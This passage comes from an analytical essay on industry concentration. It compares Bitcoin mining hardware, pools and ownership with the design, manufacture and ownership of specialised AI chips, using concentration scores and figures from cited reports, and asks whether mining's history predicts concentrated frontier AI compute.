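Mining has also become less concentrated by country, though most of the change came before the ban. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index was at least 5,700 in September 2019, counting China's share alone. It was about 2,500 in April 2021, counting the four countries in the table, and about 1,850 in mid-2026, based on Luxor's figures. The US now has the largest share, and if it banned mining as abruptly as China did, the immediate loss of mining power would be about the same size.

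A government may ban mining without intending to end it. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban in May 2026, yet its hashrate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s that quarter. Philpot quotes a specialist who says the state itself runs most of the country's machines, on power the national grid can't use, while it shuts down private miners. If so, the ban leaves the government as almost the only owner of mining machines.

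### Whose machines, and made by whom

For its 2025 report, Cambridge Judge Business School surveyed mining firms directly. Between June and September 2024, 49 of the 97 firms that registered completed the survey. They ran 268 EH/s, about 48 percent of the network's computing power, and reported that 75.4 percent of their activity was in the US.

American firms were much more willing to take part than others, and the researchers recruited partly through the Bitcoin Mining Council, an industry group. They received no data on hashrate in China, and they thought the survey's figure of 2.3 percent for Russia was far too low. They also cite an outside estimate that puts the US share at only 36 percent.

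The two American figures conflict less than they seem to, because the survey covered only part of the network. If the surveyed firms had 48 percent of the network and three-quarters of that was in the US, their American machines made up 36 percent of the world's total. The outside estimate would be exactly right if no other miner had machines in the US, which is unlikely. If the miners who didn't answer had all their machines in the US, the American share would have been 88 percent. The true share in 2024 was probably somewhat above 36 percent, because so many of the missing miners were in Russia and China.

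The survey also asked 46 of the firms whose machines they used. Weighted by hashrate, Bitmain had 82 percent, MicroBT 15 percent and Canaan 2.1 percent, with all others sharing the remaining 0.9. The concentration score is

82² + 15² + 2.1² ≈ 6,950

This is nearly four times the level at which the US Department of Justice calls a market highly concentrated. It isn't directly comparable with the shares Bitmain reported before its failed listing in 2018, because those measured sales, while the survey counted machines in use, including some bought years earlier.

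The survey's bias towards American miners could distort this figure too, if miners elsewhere prefer other makers. But the surveyed Antminers alone made up about 39 percent of the world's hashrate. For Bitmain's machines to have supplied less than half of the total, their share among miners outside the survey would have had to be below about 20 percent, a quarter of their share among those surveyed.

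Buyers have become less dependent on Bitmain for software. Among the 31 firms that answered a question about firmware, the manufacturer's own version ran only 44 percent of the hashrate. Vnish, an independent product, ran 26 percent, and firmware the firms wrote themselves ran another 18 percent. A remote shutdown feature in factory firmware, like the one critics found in Antminers in 2017, would now affect a smaller part of the network than it could have then.

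Ownership of the machines looks far more dispersed. The 49 firms together had just under half of the hashrate, an average of 1 percent each. MARA, the largest miner listed on an American stock exchange, reported about 60 EH/s in autumn 2025, less than 6 percent of the network. If no private owner was larger, the score for ownership can't have been above 600.

### Pools and the choice of payments

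Pools have become more concentrated since Gencer and colleagues measured them in 2016 and 2017. Over the second half of 2024, Foundry USA, an American pool not involved in making chips, had 35.8 percent of the hashrate. AntPool, which Bitmain founded, had 19.5 percent, ViaBTC 13.5 and F2Pool 9.4. The shares Cambridge Judge Business School lists for all pools give a concentration score of about 1,990, roughly twice the 950 implied by the earlier study.

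Even this figure may be too low. The researchers mention signs that some small pools take their block templates from a larger one. A template is the list of payments and other data that members' machines try to turn into a valid block. If pools with 10 percent of the hashrate copied AntPool's templates, two operators would choose the payments in 65 percent of blocks instead of 55 percent.

Another pool left the market in late 2026. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance said it would close its pool in November. In *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns*, Brooks (2026) expected the pool's members to move to larger operators. Binance's pool had only a 2.2 percent share at the end of 2024. If every member had moved to Foundry USA, the concentration score would have risen by about 160 points, based on the pools' shares at that time.

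| Layer | Date | Largest share | Concentration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip fabrication | 2019 | At least 50% | At least 5,000 |
| Machine making | June 2024 | Bitmain, 82% | About 6,950 |
| Machine ownership | Autumn 2025 | MARA, under 6% | Probably under 600 |
| Pools | Late 2024 | Foundry USA, 35.8% | About 1,990 |
| Countries | Mid-2026 | United States, 36.7% | About 1,850 |

F2Pool has used its control of templates to leave out payments linked to addresses under US sanctions. Its co-founder, Chun Wang, acknowledged the filtering in 2023 and said he would turn it off. The payments still went through because other pools included them.

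Two newer systems would take this choice away from operators. Most miners still communicate with their pools through Stratum V1, a 2012 protocol in which the pool sends out the template. Stratum V2 encrypts the connection and lets members build their own templates, while the pool still shares out the reward. DATUM, from a pool called OCEAN, requires members to build the template on their own copy of the Bitcoin software. If most miners built their own templates, a pool with half of the hashrate could still cheat its members, but it couldn't decide which payments went into their blocks.

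Few miners had adopted Stratum V2 or DATUM by the end of 2024. OCEAN had less than 1 percent of the hashrate, so DATUM's share was also below 1 percent. Braiins, the former Slush Pool and an early supporter of Stratum V2, had 1.8 percent, but its members could use the new protocol without choosing their own payments. Even if every machine at both pools had built its own templates, pool operators would still have chosen the payments in more than 97 percent of blocks.

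Incentives explain much of this. A miner who builds templates has to run and maintain extra software, and earns nothing more for it. Many pools also pay members a fixed amount for each unit of work, covering both new bitcoins and expected fees. The operator loses money if a member fills a block with low-fee payments, so it has a reason to keep control of the template. As with leaving GHash.IO in 2014, the miner would bear the cost of a benefit shared by everyone who uses Bitcoin.

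### Challengers to Bitmain

Intel was the best-resourced company to enter the business. In April 2022 it announced its Blockscale mining chip, rated at 26 J/TH, which it sold to other companies to build machines around, as Avalon had done in 2013. That summer, as bitcoin's price collapsed, Bitmain began shipping a more efficient Antminer, rated at 21.5 J/TH. Intel stopped developing the Blockscale line in April 2023. It could have afforded several more attempts, but it was cutting costs and had better uses for its money and engineers.

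Cambridge Judge Business School names three later entrants: Bitdeer, Auradine and Proto. Each had help that an ordinary start-up would lack. Bitmain's co-founder, Jihan Wu, took over Bitdeer when he left Bitmain in 2021. Bitdeer used many of its first machines in its own farms, so it could use its chips before winning over customers. MARA's investment in Auradine gave Auradine a large customer and MARA some protection against Bitmain. Proto belongs to Block, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey. In July 2024 the miner Core Scientific agreed to buy Proto's chips for about 15 EH/s of machines, between 2 and 3 percent of the network at that time.

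Proto's first complete machine, launched in August 2025, lets the owner replace the boards that hold the chips and keep the case, fans and power supply, which Block says should last ten years. This would weaken the advantage Vorick saw in Bitmain's cheap boards, fans and power supplies, since a miner would pay for some of those parts less often. But all these firms' sales were small in the 2024 survey, in which Auradine was one of several makers that shared 0.9 percent.

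American trade policy helped the newcomers somewhat. In 2025 the US raised tariffs on imports from China and from the Southeast Asian countries where Chinese makers had moved some of their assembly. Cambridge Judge Business School prices an Antminer S21 Pro at $6,318, so a 20 percent tariff would add $1,264. The machine draws about 3.5 kilowatts, so at the survey's median electricity price of $45 per megawatt-hour, that sum would pay for about 11 months of its electricity.

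Bitmain, MicroBT and Canaan responded by setting up production in the US. These plants assemble boards and machines but don't fabricate the chips, which the companies still design elsewhere. The plants therefore help Chinese makers keep their American customers without making the supply less concentrated. Tariffs on machines also raise costs for American farms but not for farms in Paraguay or Ethiopia. American miners gain from the tariffs only if a new maker grows large enough to force prices down.

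### The American inquiry into Bitmain

The US government has also worried that mining machines could threaten national security. In May 2024 President Biden ordered MineOne, a company with Chinese owners, to sell a mining site close to a nuclear missile base in Wyoming. In November 2025 Bloomberg revealed a wider inquiry, Operation Red Sunset, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Investigators had examined whether someone could control Bitmain's machines remotely to spy or damage the electricity grid, according to The Block's *US probes Chinese bitcoin-mining machine giant Bitmain over national security concerns* (2025).

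Bitmain called the allegations "unequivocally false", saying that it couldn't control machines remotely and knew of no investigation. Neither the inquiry's existence nor this denial shows whether remote control was possible, though Antminers did have a remote shutdown feature in 2017.

The danger to the grid would come from switching many machines off or on at once. The 345 EH/s that Luxor places in the US would draw about 9,700 megawatts at the efficiency Cambridge measured in 2024. Newer machines will have lowered that figure, and half or more of all machines run other firmware, which might not respond to a command aimed at Bitmain's. Even so, a sudden change of 1,000 megawatts can cause trouble if it hits one regional grid without warning. Grid operators otherwise value miners' ability to switch off quickly. Ethan Vera, Luxor's chief operating officer, told Philpot that miners can "power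 down in an instant" when electricity is short.

### From hashing to AI

In June 2024 only 0.46 percent of the surveyed firms' power capacity served high-performance computing, the category that includes AI. Two years later, listed miners had announced AI contracts worth more than $70 billion, by Philpot's count. Hut 8 alone had signed $26.6 billion of these contracts, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026).

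Mining had meanwhile become much less profitable. Bitcoin fell by about half from its October 2025 peak of roughly $126,000. By mid-2026 a petahash per second, or 1,000 TH/s, earned only $30 to $35 a day. Taking $32, and the average efficiency of 28.2 J/TH from the 2024 survey:

electricity used = 28.2 kW × 24 hours ≈ 0.68 MWh a day

income = $32 / 0.68 ≈ $47 per MWh

The median firm in the survey paid $45 per megawatt-hour for electricity, or $55.50 with other operating costs included. A machine of average 2024 efficiency therefore barely covered its electricity and lost about $8 per megawatt-hour after all operating costs. An S21 Pro, at 15 J/TH, earned about $89 per megawatt-hour, which left about $33 after operating costs but before the cost of the machine itself.

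In June 2024 Core Scientific signed 12-year contracts, worth about $3.5 billion, to convert about 200 megawatts of its mining sites for CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs for AI. If CoreWeave uses the full capacity all the time, Core Scientific will earn $166 per megawatt-hour of electricity that could otherwise have powered mining. CoreWeave supplies its own GPUs and pays for the electricity, so Core Scientific is in effect its landlord. CoreWeave started out mining Ethereum on graphics cards, which it could rent to other customers when mining paid less.

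IREN, another listed miner, took on more risk. In November 2025 it signed a five-year contract with Microsoft worth $9.7 billion, for about 200 megawatts of computing in Childress, Texas. That is about $1,100 per megawatt-hour, but IREN has to supply the GPUs and related equipment, which it ordered from Dell for $5.8 billion. That leaves about $445 per megawatt-hour before paying for buildings, electricity and financing. The GPUs may also be worth little when the contract ends.

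In both cases the miner's most useful asset is its connection to the grid. New data centres can wait years for one, while a farm already has a substation and permission to draw power. The land can be reused too, and sometimes the water supply or part of the cooling system. Most of the rest needs replacing. Many farms are little more than sheds with fans that blow outside air over the machines. A rack of Nvidia's recent AI chips uses about 130 kilowatts, as much as 37 Antminers, and needs liquid cooling. AI customers also want fast network links, and they need backup power because they can't switch off whenever electricity becomes expensive.

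An owner who converts a mine to AI has to move the ASICs to another farm, sell them or scrap them. IREN moved mining machines out of sites in British Columbia to make room for GPUs. Three-quarters of the firms that answered Cambridge Judge Business School's question about retired machines said they reused, sold or donated them. When a large American miner converts a site, its older machines may end up with smaller owners who have cheaper power. Luxor's data are consistent with this. Hashrate rose 26 percent in Paraguay and 35 percent in Ethiopia in the year to mid-2026, but the data don't show where those countries' machines came from.

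Miners also sold bitcoins to pay for the conversion to AI. Listed companies sold more than 32,000 in the first quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to *Bitcoin mining capitulation*. Miners worldwide received only about 40,500 new bitcoins in that quarter, so the listed companies must have been selling bitcoins they had saved.

The amount of hashrate listed miners gave up is less clear. The network's monthly average fell from 1,066 EH/s in the first quarter to 940 in the third. The US accounted for 30 of the 64 EH/s lost between the second and third quarters, nearly half, though it had 37 percent of the network. Philpot attributes the American loss to unprofitable machines and sites converted to AI, but does not estimate the share of each. Listed miners' conversions could therefore explain at most 30 EH/s of the American loss in that quarter, or about 850 megawatts at the 2024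 average efficiency, and probably explain much less.

Some of the missing hashrate soon came back. NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Hashrate Reclaims One Zettahash As Mining Competition Rebounds* (2026) reported that the weekly average passed 1,000 EH/s again in October, which suggests that many owners had only switched off their machines or were moving them. But on 14 November the difficulty dropped by 9.13 percent to 134.8 trillion, according to NewsBTC's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Falls 9.13%, Giving Active Miners Some Breathing Room* (2026). At that difficulty, finding a block every ten minutes takes about 965 EH/s, 14 percent less than at the peak a year earlier.

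## 2015 to 2026: who designs, makes and owns specialised AI chips

The Nvidia GPUs going into former mining sites descend from graphics cards, but Nvidia now designs them mainly for AI. Google, Amazon and others design rival chips that were never graphics processors. All of these chips are specialised, though much less narrowly than a mining ASIC, which can be built around SHA-256 because the algorithm stays the same for years. Engineers keep changing how AI models work, so a chip that could run only one model would soon be useless.

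### What AI chips do well

A neural network's main operation is matrix multiplication. Each layer multiplies a grid of input numbers by a grid of learned numbers, called weights, and passes the result to the next layer. Google built its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which it began using in 2015, around a block of circuits for this operation. Each cell in the block holds one weight. Inputs flow in from the edge, and on every clock tick each cell multiplies the input reaching it by its weight and adds the product to a running total from its neighbour.

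The seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, uses blocks of 256 by 256 cells, each of which does 65,536 multiplications per clock cycle without storing partial totals in memory. But Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026), in *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, point out that large blocks waste work on small matrices. If a matrix is only 128 numbers wide, half the cells multiply by zero. This limits part of Llama 3 8B, a small language model from Meta, to half the block's speed. A width of 64, which OpenAI chose for its gpt-oss models, limits the speed to a quarter. A GPU's matrix units work on smaller pieces and lose almost nothing on the same models.

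AI chips also use shorter numbers. Halving the bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, which leaves little or no room for further gains.

Memory matters far more in AI than in mining. A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time, and the chip has to read the model's weights again for each token. Suppose a simple model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, and the memory delivers 7 trillion bytes a second, roughly Ironwood's speed. Reading the weights takes 10 milliseconds. The arithmetic takes about two operations per weight, or 140 billion in total. Ironwood can do that in 0.03 milliseconds at its peak of 4.6 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second. With one user, the arithmetic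 circuits would be idle more than 99 percent of the time. If the chip writes a token for each of 256 users every time it reads the weights, the arithmetic takes about 8 milliseconds, nearly as long as the reading.

Designers therefore surround the processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of fast memory chips that are the most expensive component of an AI chip. AI chips also need fast links to each other, because the largest models don't fit on one chip and the chips running them must constantly exchange results. Each Ironwood chip connects directly to six neighbours, in groups of up to 9,216 chips. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs through switches.

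### How GPUs caught up

Nvidia put matrix units, which it calls Tensor Cores, into its V100 GPU in 2017. The K20X card that Xie and colleagues compared with a deep learning ASIC had none, which is one reason the ASIC's 199-fold advantage is a poor guide to how it would compare with later GPUs. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 of 2016, the flagship before the V100, but delivers roughly 200 times the performance.

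Nvidia has also led on some of the shorter number formats. Its H100 of 2022 had circuits for 8-bit floating-point numbers. Google first built such circuits into a TPU three years later, with Ironwood, although its first TPU used 8-bit whole numbers. Nvidia's Blackwell generation added 4-bit arithmetic, which Ironwood lacks. TPUs are flexible enough to run Google's search, advertising and Gemini models as well as other companies' models.

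The distinction between GPUs and ASICs is less sharp in AI than it was in mining. The remaining differences are mostly in the size of the matrix units, the way chips connect, and the software.

### Ironwood against Blackwell

Ibarra and colleagues, who write for SemiAnalysis, measured both designs running Qwen3.5 397B, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The tests used 8-bit numbers, prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000 tokens. B200 and B300 are two versions of Nvidia's Blackwell. The costs are SemiAnalysis' estimates of total cost of ownership, based for Ironwood on the price an outside buyer would pay.

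| | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per million tokens, at 100 tokens a second per user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Tokens a second per chip, at 20 tokens a second per user | 9,364 | 8,903 | 8,925 |
| Implied cost per chip-hour | $1.21 | $1.73 | $2.26 |
| Implied cost per million tokens, at 20 tokens a second per user | $0.036 | $0.054 | $0.070 |

The implied figures come from the article's ratios and its estimate that Ironwood costs Google itself $1.03 an hour. At the slower setting, Ironwood produces 50 percent more tokens per dollar than the B200. It is only 5 percent faster at that setting, so nearly all of the advantage comes from its lower hourly cost.

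Much of that cost difference is probably Nvidia's profit. Epoch AI estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave its price as $30,000 to $40,000. In Peng and colleagues' simulation, too, avoiding the prices of chip sellers and cloud companies saved more than the better design did. A company can therefore gain from its own chip even if the chip is no better than Nvidia's.

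The test also suited Ironwood in some ways. Google chose the model as the first to optimise for its new public software, and its engineers spent hundreds of hours on it. Nvidia still leads when its GPUs use 4-bit numbers, though this makes the model's answers somewhat worse. Ironwood users also waited longer for the first token, 5.4 seconds against 3.8 on the B200 at the slower setting.

Nvidia's larger system, the GB300 NVL72, delivered about 30 percent more performance per dollar than Google's Ironwood TPU at medium response times, even when Ironwood was priced at Google's internal cost. The Nvidia system used separate groups of chips for reading prompts and writing answers, which the public TPU software couldn't yet do well.

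Both designs already have successors. Schilling's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin appeared in a 2026 round of the industry's standard benchmark. Google has split its next generation into the TPU 8t for training models and the TPU 8i for inference, which means running trained models. Ibarra and colleagues, who are openly enthusiastic about TPUs, expect the 8i to compete with Rubin.

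### Chips to keep, rent out or sell

| Designer | Chip | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU, in use since 2015 | Google, cloud customers and, more recently, outside buyers |
| Amazon | Trainium, announced in 2020 | Amazon and its cloud customers |
| Microsoft | Maia, announced in 2023 | Microsoft, for services in its own data centres |
| Meta | MTIA, announced in 2023 | Meta, first for ranking posts and advertisements |
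| OpenAI, with Broadcom | Announced in October 2025 | OpenAI |
| Huawei | Ascend | Buyers and cloud customers, mainly in China |

These programmes overlap more than the table shows. Google designs the TPU's overall structure, but the American chip company Broadcom turned most of those designs into physical layouts, ordered the chips from TSMC and sold them to Google. Broadcom also works on chips for Meta and OpenAI. Its agreement with OpenAI covers 10 gigawatts of equipment, with the first machines due in late 2026 and the last by the end of 2029.

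Google at first used TPUs only internally, began renting them out in 2018, and now sells some outright. Its biggest outside customer is Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has committed to more than a million Ironwood TPUs, with at least 400,000 bought and 600,000 rented.

Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each can do per second. An Ironwood chip counts as about 2.3 H100s, so the 400,000 chips would equal roughly 920,000 H100s. In *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), Epoch AI put the world total at around 20 million H100-equivalents in May 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, equal to 2 million H100s and twice the computing power it shipped in the second.

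Anthropic's filing to list its shares disclosed $800 billion in contracts for TPUs and GPUs (Downing, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*). Its computing bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion. At that rate the contracts would last about 45 years, so the company must expect to use far more computing power. Its bill is already large enough to justify a custom chip under the two-for-two rule.

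Selling chips to outsiders also means supporting their software. Most AI developers write their models in PyTorch, a programming framework that works best on Nvidia's chips. Google has been translating PyTorch models into JAX, its own framework, but is replacing that method with one that lets PyTorch treat a TPU as an ordinary device. Small software details can greatly affect speed. In one test with a small model, Google's engineers made TPUs generate tokens 49 percent faster by changing only how much data the software handled at a time. A Bitcoin miner switching from Bitmain to MicroBT doesn't face comparable software work, because both companies' machines do the same calculation.

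Huawei's position depends on US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. The US has also cut Huawei off from TSMC, so the company uses a separate manufacturing chain. The research firm IDC counted about 4 million AI chips delivered in China in 2025, of which Nvidia supplied 55 percent and Chinese firms 41 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%*. Nvidia had claimed 95 percent before the restrictions. But unit counts are a poor measure of computing power. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

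### What became of the independent designers

*Top 30+ AI Chip Makers* (Dilmegani, 2026) lists more than 30 companies, but these include foundries and makers of phone chips. Far fewer compete with Nvidia in data centres.

Cerebras makes each processor from nearly a whole silicon wafer, which leaves room for far more fast memory than on an ordinary chip. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, reportedly for more than $10 billion. Cerebras also has a partnership with Amazon's cloud business, according to an article listed in the "AI hardware" directory on gwern.net. So an independent chip designer can survive, though Cerebras relies on very large customers.

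Jonathan Ross, who had worked on the first TPU, founded Groq in 2016. Groq's chip keeps a model's weights in on-chip memory, which avoids the wait for HBM. But each chip has only 230 megabytes of this memory, so the 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example would need about 300 chips.

In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology, reportedly for about $20 billion, almost three times the $6.9 billion at which investors had valued Groq that September. Ross and other senior staff moved to Nvidia. The licence isn't exclusive, and Groq kept its cloud service and remained formally independent. The deal gave Nvidia a rival's technology and several of its leaders without reducing the number of companies.

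Etched's approach came closest to that of the mining ASIC. In June 2024 the company announced Sohu, a chip that could run only transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models. Etched said a server with eight Sohu chips would replace 160 H100s, a 20-fold advantage per chip that no outsider had been able to check. Changes in model design are a risk for such a chip. Qwen3.5 combines the attention layers of a standard transformer with layers that work quite differently, and a chip with fixed transformer circuits might run those badly or not at all.

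Larger companies bought other start-ups. Intel bought Habana Labs for about $2 billion in 2019, and SoftBank bought the British designer Graphcore in 2024.

### Concentration among designers and suppliers

The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million of them by the end of 2025. Nvidia accounted for about half of those chips and over 66 percent of their computing power, and Google was second. Nvidia's share of the computing power alone gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman score of at least 4,400.

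In *Nvidia Fiscal Q2*, Kindig (2026) cites industry researchers who expect Nvidia's share of the market to fall from about 90 percent to about 70 percent by the end of 2026. Epoch AI already puts the share lower, probably because the two estimates count different things. A share of sales gives more weight to Nvidia's expensive chips and may miss chips that Google or Amazon makes for itself. Either way, custom chips have made design less concentrated.

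They have had much less effect on manufacturing, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all send their designs to TSMC. Huawei's Ascend made up roughly 6 percent of AI chips in 2025. If TSMC made all the others, its share was about 94 percent and the score for fabrication was about 8,900. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the world's HBM, and even equal shares would give a score of about 3,300. HBM may have been the tightest limit on production in late 2025. Earlier in the supply chain, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns on advanced chips.

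| Layer | Date | Largest share | Concentration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet machines | 2026 | ASML, 100% | 10,000 |
| Chip fabrication | 2025 | TSMC, about 94% | About 8,900 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 2025 | Three main makers | At least about 3,300 |
| Chip design | End of 2025 | Nvidia, over 66% | At least 4,400 |
| Ownership | End of 2025 | Five firms, 71% together | Roughly 1,000 to 1,300 |
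| Countries | 2022 to 2026 | United States, 72% | About 5,300 |

For the last row, Epoch AI used customs and production records to estimate that 72 percent of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the US and about 10 percent in China. Smuggling makes the Chinese figure uncertain. Epoch AI's estimates of the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 range from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents.

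### Who owns the chips

Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. They are known as hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Google owned the most, because of its TPUs. If the five had owned equal shares, the concentration score for ownership would have been just over 1,000. If Google had owned 30 percent and the other four had split the remaining 41 equally, it would have been about 1,300. Both scores are moderately concentrated by the US Department of Justice's thresholds.

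Few of these companies disclose how many chips they own, so Epoch AI estimates ownership from sales. It divides Nvidia's revenue by estimated chip prices, then allocates the chips to buyers using Nvidia's statements about its customers, analysts' estimates and the buyers' capital spending. *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its counts as ranges, with the top typically about twice the bottom. Its estimates for Amazon's Trainium are the least certain.

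Measuring computing power by 8-bit speed also leaves out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI has since built an index that includes both. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold growth in 8-bit computing power.

The hyperscalers' share rose as custom chips spread, and part of the reason is simple arithmetic. Epoch AI credits every TPU and Trainium chip up to the end of 2025 to Google or Amazon, but only a little over half of Nvidia's sales to the five. If custom chips make up a fraction x of all computing power, and hyperscalers buy 55 percent of the rest, then

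hyperscalers' share = x + 0.55 × (1 − x)

For the hyperscalers' share to rise from 63 to 71 percent in this way alone, x would have had to rise from 18 to 36 percent. But all chips other than Nvidia's, including those from AMD and Huawei, made up less than 34 percent at the end of 2025, so the hyperscalers must also have bought a larger part of Nvidia's output. Nvidia's statements support this: cloud providers, not counting Meta, brought in about 45 percent of its data centre revenue in the quarter to July 2024 and about 50 percent a year later. But in the quarter to January 2026, the figure was only slightly over 50 percent with Meta included, and Nvidia said revenue from its other customers was growing faster.

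Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts rented chips as belonging to the cloud company, so its figures don't show who uses them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all the chips they used. xAI, now part of SpaceX, was the only major company devoted to AI development that owned most of the chips it used. The hyperscalers also use their chips for advertising, search and other customers' work. In May 2026, the leading AI developers together still used less than half of the world's AI computing power.

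Direct sales of TPUs could start to reverse the trend in ownership. Counting the 400,000 chips Anthropic bought as Anthropic's rather than Google's would lower the hyperscalers' share by up to 4.6 percentage points, based on the world total in May 2026. The effect will be smaller if the total grows before the chips arrive. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, said in September that OpenAI and Anthropic were becoming hyperscalers (Millward, 2026, *Broadcom Q3 Results*). Tan also said that Broadcom could ship "significantly more" chips than it had forecast, but wondered whether customers could install them in time.

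## How far the mining case applies to frontier AI compute

Bitcoin's history might suggest that custom chips will put frontier compute into fewer hands. The argument would run like this:

1. Specialised chips cost a great deal to design.
2. Few firms can afford to design them.
3. Those firms, or the customers they favour, gain an advantage over everyone else.
4. Control of the computing therefore ends up with a few.

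Writers on AI policy rarely spell this out. Taylor's group used mining to predict when companies would build their own chips, which is a question about cost. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) compares the Bitcoin network with the computing power volunteers might assemble for AI. In the interview *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*, Heim mentions mining only as malware that hackers run on other people's computers. The owners notice because their machines slow down, and he expects data centres to notice stolen AI computing in a similar way. Sastry and colleagues devote an appendix to comparing compute with uranium. The four steps above are therefore a reconstruction, and any lesson for AI from Bitmain or China's ban is an inference that none of these works tests.

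### Testing the steps

Design costs are a bigger obstacle in AI than they were in mining. Khazraee and colleagues estimated the cost of designing a 16-nanometre mining chip at $6.5 million, while one projection for a complex 3-nanometre GPU is about $1.5 billion. But the companies that need AI computing are far richer. Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI have all commissioned chips, so design costs exclude universities and most start-ups, but not the biggest buyers.

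At first, the cost of designing mining chips kept almost no one out. Paying for production was the greater obstacle, as Bitmain's prepayments to TSMC showed. Production also limits the supply of AI chips more than design does, because nearly all designers need manufacturing capacity from TSMC and memory from the same three suppliers.

Companies that design their own chips have a cost advantage in both industries. Bitmain spent about 31 percent less to make and run an Antminer S9 than a customer spent to buy and run one. SemiAnalysis estimates that an hour on Ironwood, Google's own chip, costs Google about 40 percent less than an hour on Nvidia's B200.

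The argument's last step, from concentrated chip design to concentrated ownership, is the weak one. Bitmain sold most of its mining machines to tens of thousands of customers. Manufacturing of these machines has a concentration score of about 6,950, but their ownership probably scores under 600. AI chip design is less concentrated than mining machine manufacturing, but AI chip ownership is more concentrated than mining machine ownership, at 1,000 to 1,300. If concentrated design produced concentrated ownership, the reverse would be true of ownership. Two industries can't establish a general rule, but they show that the argument must also assume that whoever designs the best chip keeps it.

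The cost of equipment probably explains more about who owns AI chips. Epoch AI cites figures from the miner IREN showing that 1 EH/s of mining capacity costs $30 million, including buildings. At IREN's assumed 15 J/TH, that capacity draws 15 megawatts, so it costs $2 million per megawatt. IREN's order from Dell for its Microsoft contract costs about $29 million per megawatt, excluding buildings. A newcomer to mining can also start with one $6,318 machine and earn a proportional share of the reward, whereas nobody can train a frontier model on one GPU.

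### Where hashing and AI differ

Bitcoin's fixed hash function let ASICs push GPUs out of mining, but AI models keep changing, so AI chips have to be flexible. Last year's GPU can still run this year's models, which favours wider ownership because it helps owners who can't afford every new generation. The same flexibility helps Nvidia and favours fewer chip designers, because a new designer has to write software for a huge variety of models.

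The need for fast links strongly favours large owners. *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's cluster in Ohio, where hundreds of thousands of GPUs in several buildings train models as a single machine. Meta plans to expand it to about a million. One faulty server can slow or stop an entire job. While Meta trained its Muse Wonder models, interruptions came about once every 47,000 GPU-hours, which would mean one every 28 minutes on 100,000 GPUs. Meta's engineers still kept useful work above 85 percent in the first stage of training. Miners never needed engineering of this kind, because when an Antminer breaks, its owner loses only that machine's guesses.

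Even the largest owners of AI chips may run into a limit on the size of a single training run. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that a three-month run can't efficiently exceed 2 × 10²⁸ operations with the technology it considers, because moving data between chips would take longer than the arithmetic. That is about 40 times the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations used to train xAI's Grok 4, the largest run Epoch AI lists. Frontier runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate they would reach the limit a little over two years after Grok 4.

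Miners also compete for a fixed number of coins, whereas AI companies can find new customers as costs fall. One company's better chip needn't ruin another, which leaves room for more operators. But this holds only while chips are plentiful. Epoch AI expects the top AI developers to take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as total production, and spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If production can't keep up with demand, AI companies will be competing for a limited supply of chips, which would make them more like miners.

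Having the best AI model also depends on what rivals have. Epoch AI projects that about 30 notable models will have used more than 10²⁶ operations by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. More and more developers are therefore likely to reach any particular level of capability that causes concern, but few are likely to have the leading models, because the number of models drops steeply at higher compute thresholds.

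Another difference is that Bitmain sold most of its machines, while the big technology companies have mostly kept the chips they design, which concentrates ownership. Selling these chips openly could reverse this, but only if many companies buy them, and the best-known sale of TPUs is to a single company, Anthropic. Smaller chip designers also sell their chips. DCD's *A new neocloud for the agentic Edge* describes Vector Core Compute, a cloud company trying to gain an advantage over competitors by using chips from SambaNova.

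A frontier AI site is much larger and more complex than most mining farms, which limits who can build one and makes it easier for a government to find.

### The case for wider ownership

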